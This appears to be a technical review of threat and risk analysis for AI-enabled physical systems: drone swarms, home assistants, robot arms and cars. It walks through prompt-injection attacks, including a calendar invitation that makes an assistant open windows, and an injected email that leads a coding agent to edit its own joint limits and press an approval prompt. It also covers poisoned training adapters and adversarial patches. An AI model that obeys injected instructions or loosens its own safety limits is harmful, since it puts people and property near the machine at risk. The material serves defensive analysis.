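Even a careful control structure includes only what its analysts think of. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had a second team look for gaps. Their case was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a vision model detects intruders.

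The defenders, called Blue, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers, called Red, lacked full knowledge of the system and used a modified version of STPA-Sec. They worked out what any such swarm would have to do, such as avoiding obstacles and reporting intruders, and then looked for ways to make it do these things badly.

Both teams listed the same four losses, but Blue put loss of life first and Red put loss of sensitive information first. Blue's list of hazards omitted one that Red had found, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

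Red proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%), and 10 (48%) at least partly succeeded. These figures come from one exercise with one system, so they are not a general success rate for STPA-Sec, but they show that a team can follow the method and still miss many attacks. The four types of unsafe control action may cover every kind of bad command, but they don't ensure that analysts think of every way to cause one.

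Three of Red's attacks were meant to stop the drones from raising an alarm about an intruder:

| Attack | Blue's countermeasure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders dress as friendly forces | Identification tags for friendly forces | Fails |
| Intruders wear patterns that hide them from the vision model | Blue considered training the model on such patterns and filtering its input | Needs a practical test |
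| Decoys lure a drone away from the real intruders | None | Succeeds |

Walsh and colleagues report no test flights, so the outcomes seem to be judgements made during the exercise. The decoy is still a good example of an attack in which no part fails, because the drone is supposed to investigate anything ambiguous and the attacker exploits that behaviour.

Walsh and colleagues cite 2025 research by Sinha, also from their institute, which criticised security teams that test generative AI for often attacking the model alone instead of the whole system, and for not connecting their results to real-world harm. In the drone case, a test of the vision model could show whether the patterns work, but it would miss the decoy, because the model may correctly identify everything in front of the camera while the intruders are somewhere else.

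Blue could respond by sending another drone to cover the empty part of the route. That might not be enough, because Red's list also includes an attack that makes two drones investigate at once.

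## Language-model assistants and robots: from injected text to physical action

In the drone wargame, the decoy worked because the drones were supposed to investigate anything ambiguous. Language models have a similar weakness because they are supposed to follow instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model has to read, such as an email, and the model treats it as if it came from the user. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, attributes such attacks to the models' inability to distinguish reliably between data and instructions.

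A model without tools can respond to an injected instruction only with text. Tools are programs that the model can call to act on the instruction, for example by sending an email, unlocking a door or moving a robot arm. The consequence therefore depends largely on which tools the model has.

### An invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested such attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts. The smart-home attack began with a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked the assistant about upcoming events, the calendar agent (the part of the assistant that handles appointments) passed the title to the orchestrator, the language model that plans tasks and calls the other agents. Google had prevented agents from calling one another directly, but the orchestrator now had the attacker's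 instructions in its context. When the user thanked the assistant, the orchestrator called the smart-home agent, which turned on the lights, started the boiler or opened the windows.

In another version of the attack, the assistant starts a video stream of the user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides this version into the stages of a conventional malware attack. There was no reconnaissance stage. The attacker needed only the user's email address, so the threat link can include almost anyone who has written to the user.

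| Link | Entry for the window attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A burglar who knows the user's email address | Assumed |
| Vulnerability | The assistant follows instructions in a calendar title and has permission to open the window | Demonstrated |
| Attack | The burglar sends an invitation | Demonstrated by the researchers |
| Security effect | An outsider controls the assistant and, through it, the window | Demonstrated |
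| Safety effect | The open window exposes the people and property inside to an intruder | Inferred |
| Countermeasure | The assistant asks the user before it opens a window | Google tested confirmations internally |

The windows opened, so the experiment showed physical movement as well as loss of control over a digital asset. The danger to people or property is inferred, because it depends on factors outside the experiment, such as which floor the flat is on and whether a burglar is waiting.

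### What the 73% figure counts

Nassi and colleagues adapted the carmakers' TARA to people who use an assistant. They rated the impact of 14 threats by the worst effect on finances, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do. By their description, the window attack gets:

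(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Any average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and 13 of the 14 threats reached this level.

According to the paper, 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. However, it lists four critical, two very high and four high risks, or 10 of 14 threats (71%). The paper's table gives two delivery routes for the video attack, and counting them separately would give 11 of 15, or 73%.

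Neither figure is a good measure of physical danger. Only three of the 14 threats involve operating equipment in the home. The window attack is rated critical because of its effect on privacy, since someone could photograph the user through the open window. Its safety impact is rated severe, which on its own would make the risk very high. The safety scale also includes mental distress, so an assistant that reads out abuse and one that switches on the boiler are both rated "moderate". An analyst looking for hazards would have to go back to the separate safety ratings.

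The paper also describes all 14 threats as demonstrated, but it reports no new experiments for three of them. For disinformation, it relies on an earlier demonstration by others. It presents phishing as another possible use of the spamming technique, and a self-spreading email attack as a possible extension of the email theft.

### The reassessment and Google's response

Nassi and colleagues then proposed several countermeasures, including isolating agents from one another, asking the user to confirm risky actions, and checking whether the assistant behaves differently when it has read outside material. With these in place, they rated six threats as medium, four as low and four as very low.

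This was a new judgement, not a new test. They assumed that an attacker would now need a cluster of powerful processors, expert skills, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The likelihood becomes:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

The limit for "unlikely" is 1.2. If one factor were a point higher, for instance because the attack needed less equipment, the average would be 1.33 and the window attack would go back from medium to high.

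The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had since deployed its own measures: more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests and said the results confirmed the defences, but its statement gives no success rates. Google also called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the devices responding. The paper's lower ratings apply to the researchers' proposals, so they don't measure Google's defences.

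Google's changes may well have stopped these particular attacks, but newer models remain open to injection. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested coding agents, which write and run their own programs, as controllers of a simulated robot arm. They used three recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Eleven of their 36 tasks contained an indirect injection, for example in an email or a supposed software update. In every setting, the attack succeeded in nine or ten of these 11 tasks (82% or 91%).

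In one of these tasks, an email caused the agent to reduce a joint's permitted rotation from 320 to 40 degrees. Sun and Zhang counted such an attack as successful once the agent had changed the configuration file, even if the arm never moved. They also ran five tasks once each on a real arm, but none involved an injection. Their results are therefore strong evidence for the security effect but weaker evidence for the safety effect.

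### Chains across four layers

The assistant and the robot arm each show one way for an attack to reach a machine. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, survey many more for embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. They divide such a system into four layers:

- The physical interaction layer contains the sensors, motors and power supply.
- The system and middleware layer contains the operating system, the drivers and the software that carries messages between programs.
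- The algorithm and decision layer contains perception, planning and any language model.
- The cloud–edge and data layer contains training data, remote servers and updates.

An attack can enter at one layer and cause harm at another. The survey gives three examples.

| Chain | Steps | Basis given for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor signal | A laser pulse makes the perception software report an object that isn't there; the planner reacts; the vehicle brakes hard | Published laser, optical and acoustic attacks on sensors |
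| Compromised controller or middleware | An intruder joins the robot's message network; the robot accepts a false speed command; a motor exceeds its safe limits | Published attacks on robot controllers and on the communications of remotely operated systems |
| Contaminated training data | A poisoned example enters the training set; the model learns a hidden trigger; a particular scene sets off an unsafe movement | No experiment cited for the sequence |

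Feng and colleagues call these chains illustrative and say they reconstructed their worked examples from published experiments. Evidence therefore supports individual steps, but the table doesn't describe three complete attacks that somebody carried out.

The links between steps need checking in each chain. In the sensor chain, a planner may ignore a false object, as the tests on invented traffic signs showed. In the second chain, the steps describe an intruder on the message network, but some of the evidence concerns weaknesses in a controller. Both routes end in a false motor command, but a flaw in one does not prove that an attacker can use the other. The false speed command also bypasses the AI component, as the replaced steering command on the small vehicle did.

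The training-data chain has the widest gap between attack and physical effect, because the poisoning and the unsafe movement can be months apart and may require different people. Suppose separate studies found success rates of 80% for planting a trigger, 80% for activating it and 80% for turning the model's output into movement. The whole chain would then succeed 51% of the time, but only if all three rates apply to the same robot and each was measured after the previous step had succeeded. If the robot's software discards the kind of output that the poisoned model produces, the chain's success rate is zero.

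### From poisoned training data to a robot car's wheels

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested a version of the training-data chain all the way to physical movement. They used a small robot car that takes plain-language text commands, such as "move forward". A language model converts each command into a few numbers for speed, turning and duration, and the control software passes these to the motors.

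The attacker in this scenario publishes an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a language model for a particular task. Xie and Wei-Kocsis trained such adapters on about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to turn the car left whenever a command contained a certain ordinary phrase. The attacker needs no access to the car afterwards, because an unsuspecting user can supply the phrase.

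They tried two kinds of poisoning on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small and dated by current standards. In the first, the poisoned examples changed the model's written plan, for instance from "move forward" to "turn left". This did not reliably affect the car, because when the software then prompted the model for the numerical command, the model followed the user's original request. In the second, the poisoned examples contained the false numerical command itself, and the car turned left.

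As a countermeasure, a second language model compared each command with the user's request and blocked any that didn't match.

| Result of poisoning the numerical command | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 83% | About 20% |
| Car obeys normal commands correctly | Over 93% | Similar |
| Delay before the car responds | Under 1 second | 8–9 seconds |

In the failed version, an analyst who had read only the poisoned plan would have wrongly predicted a wrong turn. The language-model stage that followed the plan acted as an unplanned countermeasure, much like the tracker in the STOP-sign tests. This protection is not general. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports that in simulated household tasks, nearly every harmful action the model chose was carried out, and the rates of attempted and successful harmful actions differed by an average of only two percentage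 points.

The check's delay could also create a hazard. If a command to stop also had to wait eight seconds, a car moving at one metre per second would travel another eight metres. A stop button therefore has to bypass both language models.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested in simulation and on the physical car but do not report the number of trials for each, so the 83% is not a measured rate for the real car alone. They also assumed the attack's first step, that someone downloads and installs the adapter. They recorded no collisions. Their only safety evidence is the wrong left turn, which is a hazard only if there is something for the car to hit.

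*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, on a real robot arm. A printed pattern reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. These figures measure task failure and don't show how often the arm did something dangerous.

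Researchers also remove much of the danger from their tests. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an operator stood by to stop the arm if it left its workspace or hit the table. The tests in *HazardArena* (2026) used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, an unlit cigarette and a disconnected power strip. These precautions are necessary, but they mean the severity of real consequences remains an estimate.

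### A vulnerability without a faulty line of code

Ordinary software flaws are often listed in a public database and fixed with a patch. But a model that follows instructions in a calendar title may have no faulty line of code to fix, because its developer trained it to follow instructions in text. Tools that build chains from published flaws, such as SAFT-GT for drones and SAMD for medical devices, could easily miss this vulnerability.

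The analyst can look for a missing barrier instead. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, mapped where data enters and leaves a ground robot that uses a language model in the cloud. They traced three chains to unsafe movement and tied each to at least one published attack:

- A user's text reaches the motors without any independent check of its meaning.
- The vision software turns something in front of the camera into text that the model treats as an instruction.
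- The cloud model fetches outside material by itself, so the material never passes through the robot operator's own checks.

Each description can go into the vulnerability column and suggests where to put a barrier. The analysis excludes poisoned training data, so it would not have found the robot car's adapter.

Rating the probability is harder, because small changes can decide whether an attack works. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed a driving model a sign reading "Proceed" when the model should have stopped. It ignored the sign in one colour scheme and obeyed it in another. When they searched systematically for effective wording and appearance, the resulting signs succeeded in at least 87% of trials on a real robotic vehicle.

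A model can also produce different outputs from the same input, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes in photographs of a sorting robot's table and asked three models to plan the next movement. They repeated every combination ten times to account for this variation. Across 20 notes, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models are now old, and the experiment tested only their plans, without moving a robot.

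An average success rate of 5% can describe very different situations. If every note works one time in 20, independently of earlier attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. If one note always works and the other 19 never do, repeating a failed note is useless, but an attacker who finds the working one succeeds every time. The developer could block that note, whereas the first situation calls for a barrier outside the model. The analyst should therefore record the success rate for each input as well as the average.

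The severity of an attack depends more on what the assistant is permitted to operate than on how the attack is worded. Nassi and colleagues gave the light, boiler and window attacks the same likelihood, but rated the window attack as a critical risk and the other two as high because the assistant controlled different devices in each. A company that connects an existing assistant to a door lock should redo the risk analysis, even if the model has not changed.

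### Stopping the model, the command or the movement

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested six models and found that they refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% in 612 trials on a physical robot. These requests came directly from the user. An injected instruction can be harder to recognise, because it may ask for something that would be harmless if the user had requested it.

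Defences against injected text work better in some tests. Samarakoon and colleagues found that warning the model to ignore text in the scene was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, and that masking all text before the model received the image was 100% effective. But a robot that can't read labels may be unable to sort medicines.

Limits on a language model's tools work outside the model. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) lets the model propose actions but checks each one against a mission that the operator has digitally signed. The mission specifies the permitted objects, places, actions and times, and text captured by a camera cannot change it. In 240 trials, two models followed an injected change 109 times, and the check rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. The evaluation was preliminary and did not include a moving robot. The check would accept a dangerous action if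 the signed mission allowed it.

Chepuri and Srivastava therefore add a separate safety gate. In one of their examples, a hospital robot obeys a false notice and takes medicine to the wrong nurses' station. A collision detector would not stop the robot, because it drives safely, yet a patient may miss a dose. The permission gate is more useful against this attack.

Other filters act on the robot's movement. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adjusts a robot arm's commands to keep it away from a hazardous object. In tests on a real arm, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the arm's whole body and raised collision avoidance in simulation from 23.1% to 91.2%. Neither test included an attack. Both filters locate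 obstacles from sensor data, so a false sensor signal could mislead the filter and the model together.

A mechanical interlock physically blocks a movement or cuts the power when, for example, someone opens a guard door. It doesn't depend on the model or its sensors. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "intervention authority" for the power to change, reject or replace an action, and notes that detection cannot prevent harm unless someone or something can intervene in time. An interlock has this authority by design, although it cannot distinguish authorised from unauthorised movements.

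The smart-home window shows how these measures differ. The entries are illustrations.

| Countermeasure | Effect on the window attack | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to ignore instructions in invitations | The window opens less often | Wording that the model does not recognise |
| The user has to confirm on the phone | The window stays shut unless the user agrees | A user who agrees without reading |
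| The assistant has no permission to open windows | The assistant cannot open the window | Another app that has permission |
| A metal restrictor limits the opening to ten centimetres | The window opens, but nobody can climb in | Loss of privacy and heat |

The window restrictor is the strongest measure against burglary because it works whatever the assistant does. Removing the assistant's permission to open the window is better for privacy because the window then stays shut. A household that wants the assistant to open windows for ventilation could combine the restrictor with a confirmation step.

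A robot's designer also has to make sure that the agent cannot remove its own limits. The joint limit in Sun and Zhang's test was a number in a file that the agent could edit, so it offered no protection against an injected instruction. In another task, the agent received an email with a request to press Enter while the computer displayed a prompt for permission to install malicious software. The robot's arm could give the approval that the agent's software was supposed to obtain from a person. Safe limits therefore belong in a controller that the agent cannot change, and the confirmation button has to be out of the arm's reach.

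## How analysts check a finished chain: expert errors, ratings and incident records

Experts chose most of the ratings in the chains for ships, cars and home assistants, and they make mistakes. *Method for Enhancing FMECA (XMECA) Safety Assessment Procedures* (Babeshko, Kharchenko and Leontiiev, 2025) lists 22 mistakes that an analyst can make in an FMECA-family table, such as the IMECA table used for the ship. Thirteen make a system look safer than it is, and the other nine make it look more dangerous.

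### Twenty-two ways to get a table wrong

A group of experts rated how probable and how severe each mistake is. The scores below are the product of the two average ratings.

| Subject | System looks too safe | System looks too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Some missing: 3.36 | Too many: 5.52 |
| Ways of failing | Some missing: 2.25 | Too many: 5.98 |
| Criticality | Too low: 3.20 | Too high: 5.06 |
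| Detection | Failure wrongly treated as detected: 3.91 | Failure wrongly treated as undetected: 4.41 |
| Number of simultaneous failures | Too low: 2.08 | Too high: 4.40 |
| System levels | Some missing: 3.57 | Too many: 6.00 |
| Interactions between levels | Ignored: 2.89 | Too many: 5.75 |
| Software faults | Some missing: 3.23 | Too many: 5.94 |
| Hardware faults | Some missing: 3.04 | Too many: 5.94 |
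| Multiple faults in different components at one level | Ignored: 3.04 | – |
| Multiple faults in different components at different levels | Ignored: 3.60 | – |
| Multiple faults in different versions | Ignored: 3.60 | – |
| Possible attacks | Ignored: 3.80 | – |

Every over-cautious mistake scores higher than every over-optimistic one. If a higher score means a greater risk, the experts worried more about needless caution than about overlooked dangers. That is possible, because excessive caution leads to expensive designs and unnecessary restrictions, but it is surprising from people who certify safety equipment.

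Babeshko and colleagues don't state how many experts gave ratings or what the ratings mean. The same scores appear in an earlier paper from the group, *Towards Trustworthy Safety Assessment by Providing Expert and Tool-Based XMECA Techniques* (2022). In that paper, ten experts, each with more than ten years' experience of safety-critical control systems for nuclear power plants, gave ratings from 1 to 3. The discussion treats higher ratings as worse, but the paper never defines 1 and 3.

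Some experts may have used 1 for the worst rating, as in "priority one". If they all did, replacing each rating x with 4 − x corrects the scores. The score for missing ways of failing then rises from 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, and the score for too many system levels falls from 6.00 to 2.40. With this correction, every over-optimistic mistake scores higher than every over-cautious one, and ignoring attacks drops from the second-highest score among the 13 over-optimistic mistakes to the second-lowest. The figure of 3.8 is therefore weak evidence of how much ignoring attacks matters.

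The list is useful whichever way the scale runs. For example, a carmaker that leaves the firm labeling its images out of the analysis has missed a component, and a shipowner who relies on the intrusion detector to notice disguised traffic has wrongly treated a failure as detected. But the list has only one entry for all attacks, so an analyst would need to check each link of a five-link chain separately. It also has no entry for contradictions between text and table, like those in the ship case.

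### Whose judgement should count?

Babeshko and colleagues propose weighting experts by the kind of experience they have. They classify each question as practical, theoretical or mixed, and each expert as mainly practical, mainly theoretical or experienced in both.

| Expert | Practical question | Theoretical question | Mixed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly practical | High weight | Low weight | Medium weight |
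| Mainly theoretical | Low weight | High weight | Medium weight |
| Both | High weight | High weight | High weight |

The organisers combine the weighted answers and convert the result back to high, medium or low. The analysts must change the table or the procedure if the result is high, and should do so if it is medium. For a low result, the paper again prints "required", presumably a misprint.

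The method has no numerical values for the weights. The published scores are the averages from 2022, so they don't show what difference the weighting makes. The classification also ignores the expert's field. Someone who trains vision models can judge whether a printed pattern will deceive a detector, but may know little about whether a driver can brake in time. For an attack on an AI component, it would make more sense to match experts to individual links in the chain.

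*Towards Trustworthy Safety Assessment by Providing Expert and Tool-Based XMECA Techniques* also gives three rules for merging tables that several experts filled in separately. In its example, three experts analysed an electronic module and listed 11, 8 and 11 ways its parts could fail.

| Rule | Rows kept | Rating used | Rows in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Every row that any expert listed | The highest | 21 |
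| Weighted | Rows that at least two experts listed | The average, rounded up | 8 |
| Optimistic | Rows that all the experts listed | The lowest | 2 |

The optimistic result should have only one row. The second row, a short circuit in a resistor, is missing from the third expert's table.

The optimistic rule is dangerous to apply to attacks because it deletes any path that one expert overlooked. In the drone wargame, it would have removed the 11 attacks that the defenders had not anticipated. The conservative rule keeps them, but if it always takes the highest rating, nearly everything may be rated high risk. A team could keep every row and record the full range of ratings so readers can see where the experts disagree.

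### Multiplying ranks can reverse the order of risks

Suppose a warehouse company uses the grid from the ship case to rate the two invented attacks below. It calls a yearly probability below 0.01 low and one from 0.01 to 0.1 medium. A single injury counts as low severity, and 2 to 10 injuries count as medium.

| Attack | Yearly probability | Injuries if it succeeds | Rating | Expected injuries per year |
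|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 2 | M × M, medium | 0.04 |
| B | 0.009 | 9 | L × M, low | 0.081 |

The company would deal with attack A first, although attack B is expected to injure twice as many people.

The order can also depend on which numbers stand for the letters. If L, M and H are scored 1, 2 and 3, M × M is 4 and L × H is 3, so the first looks worse. If they are scored 1, 2 and 5, L × H becomes 5 and the order reverses, even though the attacks are the same. Ranks show only which of two things is greater, not by how much, so their products have no fixed meaning.

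Averaging the ratings before multiplying them also hides whether the same expert gave both high ratings. If one expert rates a mistake 1 for both probability and severity, and another rates it 3 for both, the average ratings are 2 and 2, and their product is 4. The average of the experts' own products, 1 and 9, is 5. The scores for the 22 mistakes are products of average ratings.

Longer scales don't solve the problem. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the risk priority number, which is the product of severity, probability and detectability, each usually rated from 1 to 10. The 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different numbers. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

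Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, made four criticisms of grids of this kind:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.
- It can give a smaller risk the higher rating.
- Its categories are not enough to decide how to divide money among countermeasures.
- Its inputs and results need subjective interpretation, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

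Cox also showed that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Attacks may well follow this pattern if those that could kill many people also require the most skill and access.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other releases 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the standard rates damage per release, so the leak that loses less fuel per week gets the higher risk rating. Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

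Risk matrices still have practical advantages, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. They give a quick first sorting of dangers, so analysts can examine the most important ones more closely, and they are easy to explain to non-specialists. The guidance doesn't recommend them for checking numerical targets or as the only method for complex dangers. If neighbouring bands differ by a factor of ten on both axes, risks in a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

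The Ministry also warns about two ways to make a risk look smaller. An analyst can split one accident into several, each with a lower probability. Experts who know where the boundaries are may also choose estimates just below them to avoid management's attention. A company could do both with the ship's spoofing attack by giving each type of stolen login its own row.

One of the Ministry's examples, from the International Maritime Organization, adds ranks instead of multiplying them. This works if each step on both scales represents a factor of ten, because log(p × s) = log p + log s. M × M and L × H then both score 4, as they should. But adding ranks would not correct the order of attacks A and B, because their bands are too wide to separate them.

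*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with a total of 2,699 participants. A matrix was not always better than text. When the steps on the scales were unequal, labels that grew in the same way, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people to compare risks. The experiments did not test whether analysts who use a matrix choose better countermeasures.

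A matrix is therefore good enough for deciding which attacks to study first, but not for choosing between two countermeasures with similar ratings. An analyst who writes the estimated range next to each letter rating can do both, and can correct the order later if a test produces a better estimate.

### Do separate analysts find the same threats?

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared two ways of using STRIDE, the checklist behind the ship table. Forty-five master's students, most of them new to this kind of analysis, analysed a home monitoring system in 22 teams. They drew a diagram of how data moves through the system and then listed threats. Twelve teams examined each element of the diagram, and ten examined each interaction between elements. The researchers compared the teams' lists with their own reference list.

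| Result | By element | By interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per team, average | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect threats per team, average | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Precision (share of listed threats that were correct), average | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Precision, lowest and highest team | 0 and 0.87 | 0 and 0.81 |
| Correct threats per hour, average | 2.50 | 3.57 |

The experiment found no statistically significant difference between the two variants, but it could not show that they are equally good either. Teams with the same instructions differed from each other much more than the two variants' averages did. One team listed 70 threats, and 63 were counted as incorrect. Some of these were incomplete entries, because the researchers rejected any threat without a description or assumption, even if the team had identified the right element and category.

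The original experiment, with 110 students in larger teams, had higher precision, at 0.62 by element and 0.58 by interaction. Analysis by element was slightly more precise in that experiment but less precise in the replication. In both experiments, students found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four types.

Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, the share of real threats that a team finds, so their results cannot show how much the teams missed. They report that the original experiment found a significant difference in recall between the variants, but *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports none.

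Results from comparisons of other methods have also been hard to reproduce. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which a visual method helped people identify more threats than a textual one. When researchers repeated it, the two methods produced threats and security controls of equivalent quality.

Analysts' ratings vary even when they start from the same list of failures. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study at a British radiotherapy centre, staff separately rated 34 possible failures on scales of 1 to 10. For half of the failures, their ratings of severity, probability or detectability differed by more than five points. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, a group from several institutions found it harder to agree on detectability than on severity or probability, even after discussion.

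An average can hide differences between individual ratings. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest risk priority number from any individual in one group was 320, but the highest average was 207. The person who gave the 320 may have been wrong, or may have known about a danger the others had overlooked. Reviewers should ask for the reason before they accept the average.

None of these experiments involved an attack on an AI component, and the students were beginners, so experienced analysts might agree more often. Even so, the results are a good reason to have two teams work separately before comparing tables, since a single team cannot tell how much another would have added.

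### Checking a chain drafted by a language model

Language models can now draft these tables in minutes, but a reviewer has to check the drafts for invented and missing entries. Invented entries are easier to find because the reviewer can check each row, as SAMD's developers did for medical devices.

The reviewers also need to be reliable. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment on whether a diagram or a language model helps people decide if a proposed threat is real. Participants receive a ready-made list of threats, so the experiment cannot test how well they find threats themselves.

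Missing entries are harder to count, because nobody has a complete list. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population, and their method of comparing two samples also works here. Suppose that a language model and a team of experts work separately. The model finds n₁ real attacks, the experts find n₂, and m attacks are on both lists. The estimated total is:

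N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the model finds 12 attacks, the experts find 10 and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different attacks, so about four are still missing.

This calculation assumes that finding an attack on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. In practice, some attacks are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to think of, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Two language models trained on similar texts would probably share many blind spots, so comparing a model's list with one made by people should reveal more missed attacks than comparing it with another model's.

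The way reviewers judge the lists can also favour one side. For example, a high score for complete or well-written attack trees, such as those DefenseWeaver drafts for cars, would not show whether the attacks work. In a fair comparison, reviewers would see every row in the same format, without the authors' names, and test a sample on the actual system. They would also record how long it takes to remove invented rows, because this can cancel out the time saved by a fast draft.

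### What incident records can add

Records of real events can reveal dangers experts have overlooked. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incident reports from the same hospitals. Thirteen of the incidents (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they had missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the records.

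The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents usually expected them to happen again about once a year. The teams could still be right, because staff may report only a few of the failures that occur.

For attacks on AI, analysts can start with two public collections. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against machine-learning systems, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of AI-related incidents. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) compiled 93 distinct threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The threats from research papers, more than half of the total, may never have happened outside a laboratory.

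Their comparison of conventional and AI-specific threats lists only security effects for the AI-specific ones: reduced accuracy, leaked private data, unavailable models and stolen intellectual property. The number of threats in such a collection is therefore a poor measure of injuries, and an analyst has to read the individual records.

A record supports a whole chain only if it shows that somebody acted deliberately, that the attack affected an AI component, and that physical harm followed. Many records show only some of these things. The US reports on medical devices include injuries that required no attacker, the insulin pump recalls concerned only potential attacks, and the researchers who opened windows with a calendar invitation were attacking their own devices.

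Finding no record of harm from an attack is only weak evidence that the attack is rare. Someone who puts a sticker on a STOP sign can remove it before investigators arrive, and the car's log may show only that the detector reported no sign, so the investigators could record an ordinary detection error. Companies may also keep attacks secret, and a new type of machine has had little time to produce any records.

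Even perfect records leave some uncertainty. Suppose a fleet has operated for 10,000 vehicle-years without a recorded attack. If the true rate were 3 attacks per 10,000 vehicle-years, and attacks occurred independently, the probability of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Statisticians often use this 5% level to set an upper limit, so the records are compatible with any rate up to about 3 per 10,000 vehicle-years. If investigators recognise only one attack in ten, the limit rises to about 30. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but publishing one attack method could lead to many attacks within weeks.

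Records are more useful for checking individual links. Repair records can show how long recovery takes, and reports of accidental errors can show what a machine does when its AI component gives a wrong output, whatever caused the error.

### A checklist for each link

| Part of the chain | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Threat | Access records or past incidents showing that this kind of person could get the access the attack needs |
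| Vulnerability | A demonstration on the version in use, or a published flaw that someone has confirmed in that version |
| Attack | The success rate under realistic conditions, the number of attempts, and the error rate without an attack |
| Security effect | A log or measurement showing which data, output or command changed |
| Safety effect | A closed-loop test of the whole machine that counts dangerous events, and an estimate of how often people are nearby |
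| Countermeasure | The same test with the countermeasure in place, against an attacker who knows about it |
| Ratings | The numerical range behind each letter, the reason for it, and any disagreement between experts |

If an entry lacks evidence, the analyst can keep it but should mark it as an assumption and name the test or record that could confirm it.
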